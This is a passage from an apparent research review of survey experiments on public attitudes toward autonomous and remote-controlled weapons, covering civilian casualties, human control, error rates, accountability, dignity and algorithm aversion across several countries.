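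Participants might still assume that a drone makes more mistakes over a town because the surroundings are more complex. The researchers should therefore state that its accuracy is the same in both places and ask participants how many errors they expect. If those who read about the town expect more errors, perceived reliability rather than the stakes would explain part of the effect.

Adding the submarine would help to separate the effect of lethality from the effect of having people nearby. Some participants would design a submarine for the open sea and others would design one for a harbour with swimmers, using the same menu as for the drone. If people wanted an operator for the harbour submarine about as often as for the drone over the town, the danger to bystanders would matter more to them than whether the machine was built to kill. If they wanted an operator for the drone even over empty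 land, its lethality would be the more likely reason.

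## How expected civilian deaths change what people accept

Some experiments have varied how many people a strike would kill, and others have varied whether a person or a machine controlled the weapon. The results are good evidence that many people would give up some military success to spare civilians, but weak evidence that people want a human to decide because civilians are at risk.

### Choosing a weapon that saves lives

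Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, asked people in Japan to imagine leading Country A in a war against Country B. With a battle under way in one of B's cities, they could send soldiers or use autonomous weapons. The scenario gave the casualties for each choice:

| Choice | Casualties in Country A | Casualties in Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Send soldiers | 10 combatants | 100 combatants and 100 civilians |
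| Use autonomous weapons | None | 100 in total |

A second scenario replaced the autonomous weapons with remote-controlled ones, and a third replaced Country A with Japan. Everyone responded to all three. Arai and Matsumoto tested five hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People are unlikely to use autonomous weapons | 49% would use them, 24% would not and 27% found it difficult to decide |
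| Civilian casualties influence the choice more than combatant casualties do | People who expected fewer civilian casualties were much more likely to use the weapons |
| People are more likely to use remote-controlled weapons | 57% would use them, a difference the researchers call not significant |
| People are more likely to use autonomous weapons to defend their own country | 58% would do so, also reported as not significant |
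| Men and younger people are more willing to use them | True of men, but age made no clear difference |

Support for using autonomous weapons was strongly linked to beliefs about civilian casualties. Among people who believed the weapons would reduce civilian casualties, 78% would use them, compared with 41% of those who expected an increase. Arai and Matsumoto say this confirms their second hypothesis. But everyone read the same casualty figures, so the study did not vary civilian harm. Expecting fewer civilian casualties may have made people choose the weapons, or people who already liked the weapons may have assumed they would spare civilians.

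Some of these beliefs also contradict the scenario, in which autonomous weapons cause 100 casualties in Country B altogether, while sending soldiers is expected to cause 100 civilian casualties. Using autonomous weapons therefore could not increase civilian casualties, yet 37% of respondents said it would. These respondents may have misread the figures or disbelieved them.

This is more worrying because Arai and Matsumoto had already discarded most of their sample. They kept 445 of 1,200 responses after removing people who clearly did not understand the definition or the setting, or who answered automatically. The check is reasonable, since an answer about autonomous weapons means little if the person doesn't know what they are. But people who pass it may be more interested in military technology, and perhaps more favourable to it. The researchers saw no particular bias because the remaining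 group resembled the general population, but its attitudes could still differ.

The scenario also strongly favored autonomous weapons, which saved all ten soldiers on the side using them and halved the other side's casualties. Of the people who would use the weapons, 47% gave fewer casualties among their own combatants as their reason, 36% chose fewer casualties among the other side's civilians, and 17% wanted to keep their own soldiers from having to kill or wound people. These answers do not support the idea that civilian casualties mattered more than combatant ones.

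Support in Horowitz's American experiment was similarly higher when the weapons would protect troops or work better than the alternatives. The Japanese 49% is therefore best read as willingness to use a weapon that saves lives on both sides. It is weak evidence about whether people approve of a machine choosing targets when a human could do equally well.

### The same deaths, with and without a human operator

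Comparing remote-controlled with autonomous weapons is more useful here because both spare the user's soldiers. Biały and colleagues take the lack of a significant difference to suggest that human oversight may matter less to the public than researchers had thought.

That reading is too strong. The gap was 8 percentage points, and by a standard test, two separate groups of 445 people would differ that much by chance only about 1% of the time. Here the same people answered both questions, which normally makes such a gap even less likely to arise by chance.

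Respondents to the survey also never had to choose between the two weapons. Someone who would use either one rather than send soldiers shows no preference in these data, even if they would pick the remote-controlled weapon when offered both. When the Open Roboethics Institute asked for a direct comparison in a 2015 poll, 71% of respondents preferred their country to use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated ones.

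*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) isolated the effect of the operator more cleanly. In its scenario, an armed drone protects a supply convoy near Mosul in Iraq. The drone detects a car approaching at high speed with four people and what look like large weapons inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks and kills all four, along with five children playing near the road.

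Each participant read one of three versions. A human operated the drone in the first, and the drone was autonomous in the second. The third added that the autonomous drone "weighs the pros and cons" before deciding to attack. The five children died in every version, so the number of civilian deaths could not explain any difference in the answers.

Participants then rated statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). One group was 239 soldiers and civilian staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, nearly all men. The other was 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The ranges below cover the two autonomous versions, or all three where the drones scored about the same.

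| Statement | Defence staff, human-operated | Defence staff, autonomous | Civilians, human-operated | Civilians, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| The drone's actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | 29–31 | 29–31 |
| I trust the drone to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 | 40–43 | 40–43 |

Both groups were more worried about the autonomous drone and more supportive of the human-operated one. Civilians did not trust the autonomous drone less, however, so their extra worry may have had little to do with how often they expected it to make mistakes. Verdiesen and colleagues call their work exploratory and concede that anxiety is an emotion rather than a moral value.

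### Why the Japanese and Dutch studies seem to disagree

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In both, respondents somewhat preferred a human-controlled weapon to an autonomous one. The Japanese study seems more favourable to autonomy mainly because it also offered the option of sending soldiers, ten of whom would be casualties.

The studies also measured different things. Arai and Matsumoto asked people what they would do, while Verdiesen and colleagues asked how people felt about something a drone had done. A person could be very worried by an autonomous drone and still use it if the alternative caused twice as many casualties.

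The way the scenarios presented civilian harm probably mattered too. The Japanese scenario gave it as a number that the machine might reduce, while the Dutch one described the deaths of five children and did not suggest that another weapon would have saved them. Arai and Matsumoto criticise the Dutch study because a scenario in which civilians always die cannot show how people respond to a weapon expected to spare them.

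They also suggest that technological progress and press coverage before their June 2022 survey may have made people more accepting. That is possible, but the two studies can't show a change over time because their countries, samples and questions also differed.

### Giving up success to spare lives

To learn how much people care about civilian deaths compared with other things, researchers have to vary several features of an attack at once, as they do in a conjoint experiment. Participants choose one option from each of several pairs, such as two air strikes, and a computer picks every feature at random.

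Because of the random assignment, strikes with a high chance of success have, on average, the same mix of weapons and death tolls as strikes with a low chance. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of success by subtraction:

`effect of high success = share of high-success strikes chosen − share of low-success strikes chosen`

If people chose 55% of the high-success strikes and 45% of the low-success ones, the effect of high rather than low success would be 10 percentage points. The same data give the effect of every other feature. The Australian study could not measure each feature's effect this way because it did not vary its features at random.

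*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in January 2023 with 1,046 American adults. Participants read that Japan, an American ally, was in conflict with China and Russia, and that the United States was considering a strike on a factory making weapons for enemy warships. Each participant judged ten pairs of strikes and also rated their approval of each strike from 1 to 5. The strikes varied in the country attacked, the type of weapon, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and whether they would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

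| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
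| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |

Participants cared more about limiting civilian deaths than about a strike's chance of success. Given one strike with a 65% chance of success that would kill few civilians and another with a 95% chance that would kill very many, they were 23 percentage points more likely to choose the first. But they were choosing the lesser evil, since only about 32% approved of even the strikes with the fewest deaths.

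Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on support, and 71% of participants rated them very important, but nuclear weapons have the largest effect in the table. Adding up the effects, a nuclear strike that kills "some" people gets lower approval than a conventional strike that kills "a massive amount". So people can object to a type of weapon for reasons other than the number of deaths they are told to expect. They might object to autonomous weapons in the same way, but the six types did not include them, and Allison and colleagues leave them to future research.

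The scenario also referred to "people", not civilians. In Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, the same researchers describe the result as a preference for reducing civilian harm. Some participants may have pictured soldiers guarding the factory, but most people in a factory are presumably workers.

An earlier conjoint experiment supports this interpretation. In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger asked 3,000 Americans in August 2017 to choose between attacks on an invented country. The attacks varied in their target, their contribution to victory, the number of civilians they would kill, and how much those civilians helped their country's war effort. People's choices did not depend on whether the victims worked in munitions factories or gave the war no active support.

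People were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an attack expected to kill about 2,000 civilians than one expected to kill at most two. They were 20 points more likely to choose an attack if its contribution to victory was crucial rather than insignificant. Dill and Schubiger found no clear interaction between these two effects, so they can be added. On average, people would be about 11 points less likely to choose a crucial attack expected to kill about 2,000 civilians than an insignificant one expected to kill at most two.

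### Foreign civilians and a country's own soldiers

The attacks on Esor did not put American soldiers at risk. Dill and Schubiger also asked the same people to choose between strategies for the whole war that included American military deaths. People were about 20 points less likely to choose a strategy if it involved three million deaths among Esor's civilians instead of 3,000, or 20,000 American military deaths instead of 200.

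Taken literally, one additional American soldier's death counted for as much as about 150 additional foreign civilian deaths. This ratio is not a precise measure of how people value those lives, because few people can picture the difference between 300,000 deaths and three million, and Dill and Schubiger deliberately used larger numbers for civilians to match past wars. Even so, Americans cared much less about foreign civilian deaths when they had to weigh them against the deaths of their own troops.

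That matters for the Japanese result, where the autonomous weapons saved both, but less for a choice between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one, since neither carries a pilot. Attitudes toward that choice may be closer to those in the Esor attacks, where civilian deaths strongly affected people's views.

Experiments in Europe on drone strikes are consistent with this. For *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022. Participants read that their country planned to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. They were randomly assigned to read about either an attack by paratroopers or one of several versions of a drone strike, and rated the plan from 1 (definitely should not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should).

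Average support was 3.77 for the paratroopers and 4.00 for the drones. Support for the drones was about the same, at 4.06, when participants were reminded that the drones put none of the country's own personnel at risk, which most people probably knew already. But support fell when participants also read that "drone strikes have often caused a number of civilian casualties".

Alparone and colleagues measure the fall with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. They found a *d* of 0.27, a small to moderate effect. They also describe the fall as more than one point on the seven-point scale, but given the spread of the answers, a *d* of 0.27 corresponds to about 0.6 points. A warning that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists had a slightly smaller effect.

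In Britain, support for a drone strike was lower when it might kill even a few civilians. For *British attitudes to drones* (2013), YouGov asked separate representative samples different versions of a question. Support was 67% if the strike was certain to kill no innocent civilians and 43% if it might kill two or three. Part of the 24-point gap may come from the guarantee of no civilian deaths, which no real commander could give.

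### Do civilian deaths increase the demand for a human decision?

None of these experiments varied both civilian deaths and who controls the weapon, so none tested whether people who care this much about civilians also want a human to decide when civilians are nearby.

| Study | Varied expected deaths | Varied human control |
|---|---|---|
| Arai and Matsumoto | No | Yes |
| Verdiesen and colleagues | No | Yes |
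| Allison and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Dill and Schubiger | Yes | No |
| Alparone and colleagues | Yes, through a reminder | No |
| YouGov | Yes | No |

Expected civilian deaths can lower support for a strike without increasing the demand for a human decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of people support a strike over empty land when a human picks the target, and 50% support it when a machine does. Over a town, support falls to 40% for the human and 30% for the machine. The human's advantage is still 10 points, so the risk to civilians has not increased the demand for a human decision. If support for the machine had fallen to 20% instead, the advantage would have doubled to 20 points, and that demand would have risen.

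Concern for civilians could even have the opposite effect. In the Japanese survey, the people most willing to use autonomous weapons were those who expected them to reduce civilian casualties. Someone who thinks frightened soldiers shoot too quickly might want a machine most of all in a crowded street, while someone who thinks software cannot tell a farmer from a fighter would want a human there. Both could care equally about the people in the street. What separates them is which one they expect to hit the wrong person, a risk that researchers have since varied directly in four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*

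## Whether people give up human control when the machine errs less

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, who later co-wrote the four-country study, surveyed 999 American adults online in June 2022 for *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023). In two versions of the scenario, participants who chose human control had to accept a greater chance of killing civilians. Human control cost them no money, whereas in the Australian study it used up money that participants could have spent on other features.

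### One village, two drones

Participants read that the United States had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The commander had intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village and could choose between two drones. A human pilot "decides which target to hit with the missile" when using the remote-controlled drone, while a computer program makes that decision for the autonomous drone once someone has activated it. Neither drone would endanger UN troops, but either might mistake villagers for insurgents.

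The researchers varied this misidentification risk, and what participants read about accountability, by randomly assigning people to five groups:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Control | No figures for the risk |
| Equal risk | Data from previous operations showed the same risk for both drones |
| Equal risk and responsibility | The same, plus a statement that officers would have to answer for any unlawful killing of civilians |
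| Unequal risk | The risk was modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone |
| Highly unequal risk | The risk was much higher for the remote-controlled drone |

The researchers chose cautious figures because a strike with a high chance of killing civilians might have seemed indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. They drew partly on data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes is a civilian.

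Participants then picked a drone and explained why. Those who answered "neither" still had to pick one. Choosing the autonomous drone therefore shows only that a participant preferred it to the other drone for this strike, not that they approved of the strike or of autonomous weapons in general.

The researchers set quotas for gender and party, but 63% of the sample had a degree, compared with 48% of Americans.

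### From 7% to about two-thirds

In the control group, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the differences between groups as odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not, so 7% corresponds to odds of 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds in one group are twice those in another. To turn odds back into a share:

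`share = odds / (1 + odds)`

The odds ratio between the equal-risk group and the control group was 2.011, so the odds in the equal-risk group were about 0.075 × 2.011 = 0.151. The share was 0.151 / 1.151, or about 13%. The same calculation gives approximate shares for the other groups.

| Group | Participants | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
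| Control | 216 | | 7% |
| Equal risk | 202 | 2.011 | about 13% |
| Unequal risk | 188 | 10.24 | about 61% |
| Highly unequal risk | 204 | 1.241 (could be chance) | about 66% |

The share of people who chose the machine rose from about 13% to about 61%, which is less than five times as high. The odds ratio of 10.24 is larger because it compares odds rather than shares. The effect is very large for a survey experiment, and it came from a modest difference in risk.

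Because the groups were random, they should have contained a similar mix of people, so the shares roughly indicate how many Americans would accept the machine at each level of risk. About 13% would choose it at equal risk, and another 48% or so would if it were modestly safer for civilians. About a third would still choose the human pilot even if the machine were much safer.

That last group is larger than the 8% of Australians who opposed autonomous technologies even if they outperformed humans. But the Australians were not asked to choose between a machine and a human, and someone who doesn't object to autonomous weapons may still prefer a pilot.

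### When the risks are equal

The equal-risk group offers the best test of whether people want human control only because it prevents errors. People who want a pilot only to protect civilians have no reason to prefer one when both drones are equally likely to hit civilians. If everyone thought this way and chose at random, about half would have picked the human-piloted drone, but about 87% did.

One possible explanation is that people did not believe the risks were equal. To find out what people assume without being given figures, the researchers showed the control version to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risks. The average estimate was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. People evidently think both kinds of drone are very inaccurate and the autonomous kind is worse. Participants who believed this could easily have doubted a statement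 that the risks were equal.

But the same survey also contains evidence against this explanation. Some of the 300 respondents estimated for themselves that the risks were about equal, so they had been given no figure to disbelieve, and they still tended to choose the remote-controlled drone. Their answers are probably the strongest sign that people want a human in control for some reason besides a lower misidentification risk.

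This reason could still be practical, because two drones with the same average risk may fail in different ways. A pilot's mistakes vary from one strike to the next, while a software fault could affect every drone that runs it, perhaps for weeks before anyone notices. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka point out that algorithms can keep operating incorrectly for long periods because they lack situational awareness. One participant chose the pilot because that made the drone less likely "to perform unexpected actions". People may also have expected the pilot to be better at hitting the insurgents, and the scenario did not rule this out.

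The 87% figure is also a poor measure of how strongly people felt. Participants had to choose between options with equal risk, so a slight preference for the human counted as much as a strong one. The next group is more informative, since a modest difference in risk was enough to outweigh the preference for about half of participants. In terms of the earlier model of when a human check is worthwhile, most people seem to place some extra value on a human decision, but many of them place only a little.

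### Does it matter how much safer the machine is?

If people in the control group opposed the machine partly because they expected it to make errors, telling people that the risks are equal should raise support for it. Support was 7% in the control group (roughly 15 of 216 people) and about 13% among those told the risks were equal (roughly 27 of 202). This result is fragile because it rests on few people, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population or excluded people who could not recall the risk they had read about.

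The survey of 300 people provides an independent check. Each percentage point by which a person's own estimates favoured the autonomous drone multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.036. Closing the 18-point gap between the average estimates would multiply the odds by 1.036^18, or about 1.9. That is close to the 2.011 in the experiment, so the modest rise may well be real.

The same figure falls far short of explaining the next step, because people's estimates would have had to move by about 66 points in the machine's favour for the odds to rise by a factor of 10.24. A modest stated difference had the same effect, and a much larger one added little or nothing. People seem to have responded mainly to which drone was safer and much less to how much safer it was.

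One reason might be that people find "data from previous operations" more convincing than their own guesses. Another might be that participants had little besides the risk figures and who picked the target to distinguish the drones. Participants who saw that one drone was more likely to kill civilians may have concluded that the researchers expected them to choose on that basis. Outside the study, a small difference in accuracy could matter less to people who also hear about hacking, cost and who gets the blame.

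Carpenter had raised a version of this concern about Horowitz's earlier experiment in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Carpenter argued that researchers should learn the context of people's answers from the explanations people give, rather than build it into the question.

The Prague researchers' experiment partly follows this advice, because it included a control group that saw no figures and asked people to explain their choices. Most people in the control group who chose the pilot gave reasons related to mistakes. One thought that a real person "could probably better identify innocent civilians", and another did not believe AI was advanced enough to tell targets apart. So people were concerned about errors even without seeing the figures, though the figures may have exaggerated how much that concern affected the choice.

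A lower risk of error also seems to sway people more than military advantage does. Biały and colleagues report that in Horowitz's experiment, support was 61% when the weapons protected American troops and were more effective than the alternatives, and 41% when they were offensive and no more effective. That 20-point difference is less than half the rise between the equal-risk and unequal-risk groups. The comparison is loose, since Horowitz asked whether people supported the weapons, while the later experiment made them choose between two.

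### Accountability

Two conditions in the experiment differed only in whether participants read that officers would be held accountable. If people reject autonomous weapons because nobody would answer for a wrongful death, this promise should have made the autonomous drone more popular. The odds ratio was 1.219, equivalent to a rise from about 13% to about 16%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

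With around 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an increase of several percentage points. But the researchers repeated the comparison in a larger survey of 1,037 Americans and again found no effect. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility in their explanations.

In the larger survey, 57% of people thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. But people who held these views were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone.

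The wording may have contributed to this result. The officers in the scenario were accountable for the strike whichever drone the commander used, so a participant reassured by this might have felt better about both drones and had no reason to switch. The statement also did not explain how an officer could be responsible for a decision made only by software, a problem that critics of autonomous weapons raise. An investigator with access to the drone's records, or a named officer who had to authorise its use in each village, might have been more persuasive than a general promise.

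The Ipsos polls gave a different impression, since more than half of opponents chose "unaccountable" from a list of concerns. People may recognise accountability as a good objection when they see it on a list, but not base their choice on it.

### Dignity and ethics

Another common argument against autonomous weapons is that they violate human dignity, because a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life and treats its victims as objects. Better sensors would not answer this objection. To test its influence, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recontacted the participants in the main experiment a month later, and 836 of the 999 responded.

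Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The first was that terrorists, too, deserve dignified treatment, and the second was that nobody but a human may kill a human. For the third, they read that the government was considering a machine that would carry out executions in prisons by itself, and rated how much they agreed that it would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a single score.

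People with higher scores were more likely to have chosen the human pilot. However, the link was no longer significant when the researchers weighted the sample, and it was not significant among people who had read that the autonomous drone was safer for civilians. The researchers infer that many people set dignity aside when the machine reduces risk even modestly.

The score averages two different beliefs, so it could hide opposite effects. Someone who agrees that only humans should kill humans has almost stated a preference for the pilot, so part of the link may be built into the measure. Someone who agrees that terrorists deserve dignity might oppose the strike altogether.

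The survey of 1,037 people asked about dignity and ethics more directly, by having them compare the two drones:

| Compared with the remote-controlled drone | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Being killed by the autonomous drone is less ethical | 41% |
| There is no difference in human dignity | 71% |

People were more likely to choose the pilot if they considered the autonomous drone less ethical, but not if they considered it more undignified. In the written explanations from the main experiment, some people wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", or that humans, unlike computers, have compassion. Nobody used the word "dignity" or described victims as objects.

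The 71% may have thought that being killed by a missile is undignified however it happens. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also extends the argument beyond autonomous weapons, warning that remote platforms can "dehumanize" targets and reduce them "to data points" (Lushenko, 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*). If a pilot watching a screen already dehumanizes targets, handing the decision to software might not seem much worse.

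The researchers also tested eight perceived differences between the drones together, using about 160 people who had received no risk figures and had compared the drones before choosing one. Three predicted their choice: which drone they thought was less likely to hit civilians, which was more likely to complete the mission, and which was more ethical. With so few people, the test could have missed weaker influences, such as cost. But the result fits the main experiment, in which error mattered a great deal but was not the only influence, since most people still chose the drone with a pilot when error was equal.

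People's other reasons for wanting human control are not always easy to separate from concern about error. One participant expected the autonomous drone to kill more innocent people than "a human that can make the moral choice not to fire". This prediction rests on a belief that only a human can make that choice. A lower error rate might change the participant's mind, or they might consider it irrelevant.

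### The same test in four countries

These participants were all American, and all read about a terrorist enemy, which may have made them more willing to accept a new weapon. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, addressed both limits with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered it, recording their plan in advance so that they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the results.

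This time they varied both the misidentification risk and the enemy, which was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague, where some of the authors work, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and the enemy's identity made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

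The result for the type of enemy rules out one explanation for the American findings. If people had accepted the autonomous drone only because they cared little about what happened to terrorists, support should have fallen when the enemy was a state. The result for risk makes it less likely that the earlier shift came from something specific to Americans, such as two decades of news about their country's drone strikes.

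People in two countries can respond similarly to risk but start from different levels of support for autonomous weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of German and 30% of Chinese respondents choose the autonomous drone when it is as risky as the human-controlled one, and that making it safer raises both figures by 40 points. Half of the German and 70% of the Chinese respondents would then choose it. Governments that cite public opinion could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, even though their citizens weigh errors alike.

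### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes how users with this expectation treat any error as proof that the system is fundamentally inadequate, while they attribute a human's error to circumstances. By the same reasoning, people would blame fatigue or bad intelligence if a pilot bombed the wrong house, but would conclude that the software was defective if an autonomous drone did so.

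Under this definition, the 93% of the control group who chose the pilot were not necessarily averse to algorithms. Most of them probably believed that the pilot would make fewer mistakes, which would make their choice sensible. The 87% who chose the pilot in the equal-risk group were not ignoring better performance either. The clear cases of aversion are the people who chose the pilot after reading that the machine was less likely to hit civilians, about 39% of the unequal-risk group and 34% of the highly unequal one, though some of them may have doubted the figures.

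Researchers have also found the opposite of aversion, algorithm appreciation, in a number of studies. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* cites research in which expertise weakened or reversed aversion. If this holds for weapons, the officers who buy and use them may be more comfortable with autonomy than the citizens they act for.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) summarise earlier research as showing that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes stronger aversion to ethical concerns, particularly when automated advice affects high-risk decisions. The German students who gave up money to have humans make the more serious decisions fit this pattern.

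Two other recent studies do not. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), 52 people made decisions first alone and then with an AI's recommendations, 24 of them with low stakes and 28 with higher ones. The researchers had expected higher stakes to improve performance, but people with more at stake followed the AI's advice more often when it was wrong. The effect was small to medium and the sample was very small, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests the opposite of aversion.

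*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports two preregistered experiments on a high-stakes decision. Participants saw a human judge and an AI reach conflicting judgements, and were about equally likely to defer to either. The researchers suggest that people particularly value objectivity in criminal trials and expect it from AI. They add that this may not be the whole explanation, since other studies of criminal trials did find aversion to AI. The conflict between judge and AI may also have affected the result, they note.

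These findings may differ because the studies differed in who made the final decision. In the two studies that found no aversion, the AI gave advice and a person decided what to do with it, while the German students were choosing who would do the whole job. Someone anxious about a grave decision may welcome a machine's second opinion but still not want the machine to decide alone. An autonomous drone that selects its own targets belongs with the German study, while a drone whose recommendations an operator approves or rejects is closer to the other two.

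If that is right, higher stakes could make people more supportive of having a human in the loop and also make that human more likely to follow the machine's mistakes. The Prague researchers' experiment cannot test this, because every version involved a strike on the same village, and the human replaced the software instead of checking it.

### Error rates that nobody knows

Participants in these experiments had reliable figures for how often each drone would hit the wrong people. No commander has such figures, so the participants' choices may not mean much for real wars.

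The figures would be very hard to obtain. Suppose, as an invented example, that pilots wrongly hit civilians in 12% of strikes and autonomous drones do so in 10%. Investigators would need about 3,800 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the autonomous drones' rate were only 6%, investigators would need about 350 of each. They would also have to establish who died in every strike, often in places they could not visit, and make sure that commanders had not sent one type of drone on the easier missions.

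Past results may also be a poor guide to the next battle. An enemy can change its vehicles or hide among civilians, and software that worked well in the desert may do badly in a town. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, states that the autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan do not reliably distinguish civilians from fighters in complex urban areas. A scenario in which the machine is already better than people at telling them apart describes a technology that armed forces do not have, at least in cities.

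The experiment still has value despite this objection, because it tests how people's preferences depend on their beliefs about error, and for that the figures only need to be believable. It also resembles real life fairly well, since governments and manufacturers will make claims about accuracy that most citizens can't check. The results suggest that a credible claim of even modestly better accuracy could win over many people who would otherwise want a human pilot.

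Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka go beyond their experimental results when they conclude that if autonomous weapons prove more reliable at telling targets apart, "the public will support them". Participants had to choose one of two drones for a single strike, and heard nobody dispute the figures they were given. A citizen could prefer the safer drone for that strike and still want a treaty against autonomous weapons, perhaps because they doubt that every army would use them as carefully. The researchers also warn that the technology may never outperform humans, and they do not think the change in preferences makes regulation pointless.

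People might want a human in control partly because they are unsure of the machine's error rate. A person who would accept a machine with a proven 5% risk might reject one whose risk could be anywhere between 1% and 30%, even if the best guess were 5%. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a single figure and others a range around it, or by having two experts disagree about the machine's accuracy. If this uncertainty sharply reduced support for the autonomous drone, much of the shift to 61% would have depended on certainty about the error rate, which no armed force could offer.

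## Lethal force without a human: objection in principle or to the results

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, about a third of Americans still chose the human pilot after reading that the autonomous drone was much less likely to hit civilians. Some of them probably doubted the figures. Others may have objected in principle, believing that a machine should not decide to kill, however well it performs. People who object to the results would object less if the machine performed better, for example by killing fewer civilians. A yes-or-no poll records both kinds of objection as "oppose", although a more accurate drone would win over only those who object to the results.

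### Moral conviction and what it is about

In *Morally opposed?* (2026), Horowitz and Maxey argue that the stability of a person's attitude to autonomous weapons depends on two things. The first is whether it is a moral conviction, which Skitka (2021) describes as an attitude people see as grounded in a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. Disliking autonomous submarines because they cost too much is not a moral conviction. The second is whether the attitude concerns the weapon's inherent characteristics, such as the absence of a human decision, or its outcomes, such as the number of civilians it kills.

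Combining the two gives four categories of reasoning. An earlier draft, Horowitz and Maxey's *Morally Opposed?* (2020), combined morality with effectiveness instead and named four types of reaction. Those names fit the later categories roughly as follows, with invented examples:

| Name in the 2020 draft | Kind of attitude | Example | What might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral instinct | Moral conviction about the weapon itself | "A machine must never decide that someone should die" | Probably nothing about its performance |
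| Moral outcome | Moral conviction about results | "It is wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians" | Evidence that it kills fewer |
| Operational outcome | Practical view about results | "It will miss its targets" | Evidence that it hits them |
| Technology skeptics | Practical view about the weapon itself | "I don't like relying on software" | Perhaps familiarity |

Better performance should change both of the attitudes that concern results, but the kind of performance matters. Evidence that the weapon destroys more tanks could win over someone who expects it to miss targets, but not someone worried about civilians, who would want to see fewer bystanders killed. With good enough evidence, the person worried about civilians might even become a firm supporter, because someone who thinks sparing civilians is a duty has a moral reason to prefer whichever weapon spares more of them.

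Horowitz and Maxey tested their framework in two waves of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents reasoned in different ways, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. These findings are compatible because a moral conviction can be about outcomes. The share of people who call autonomous weapons morally wrong may therefore be larger than the share who would oppose them however much they improved.

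The finding on civilians fits the drone experiment, where a modestly lower risk to villagers changed about half of participants' choices. It also suggests that manufacturers who advertise speed or cost would persuade fewer people than those who could show that their weapon spares bystanders.

People's stated reasons can hide whether they object in principle or to the results. Someone with a gut objection may cite a practical problem, such as errors, because it is easier to defend, then switch to another, such as hacking, once the first is solved. Someone else may say "machines must never kill" when they mean that today's machines would do it badly. To tell these people apart, researchers have to ask them to assume the practical problem is solved, then ask whether they still object.

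### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues wanted to know whether people judge military AI mainly as another use of AI, as a machine that might kill by itself, or as a form of military power. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for them between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, Taiwan and China.

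Respondents rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were lethal and three were not, and the uses in each set differed in how much they left to the machine. The averages below weight each country equally.

| | Non-lethal use | Average | Lethal use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision support** | Analyse satellite images to identify enemy supply routes | 5.27 | Identify potential targets for future air strikes | 5.05 |
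| **Human in the loop** | Analyse combat information and recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | Suggest options for attack during combat | 4.92 |
| **Autonomous** | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | Detect and destroy enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention | 4.51 |

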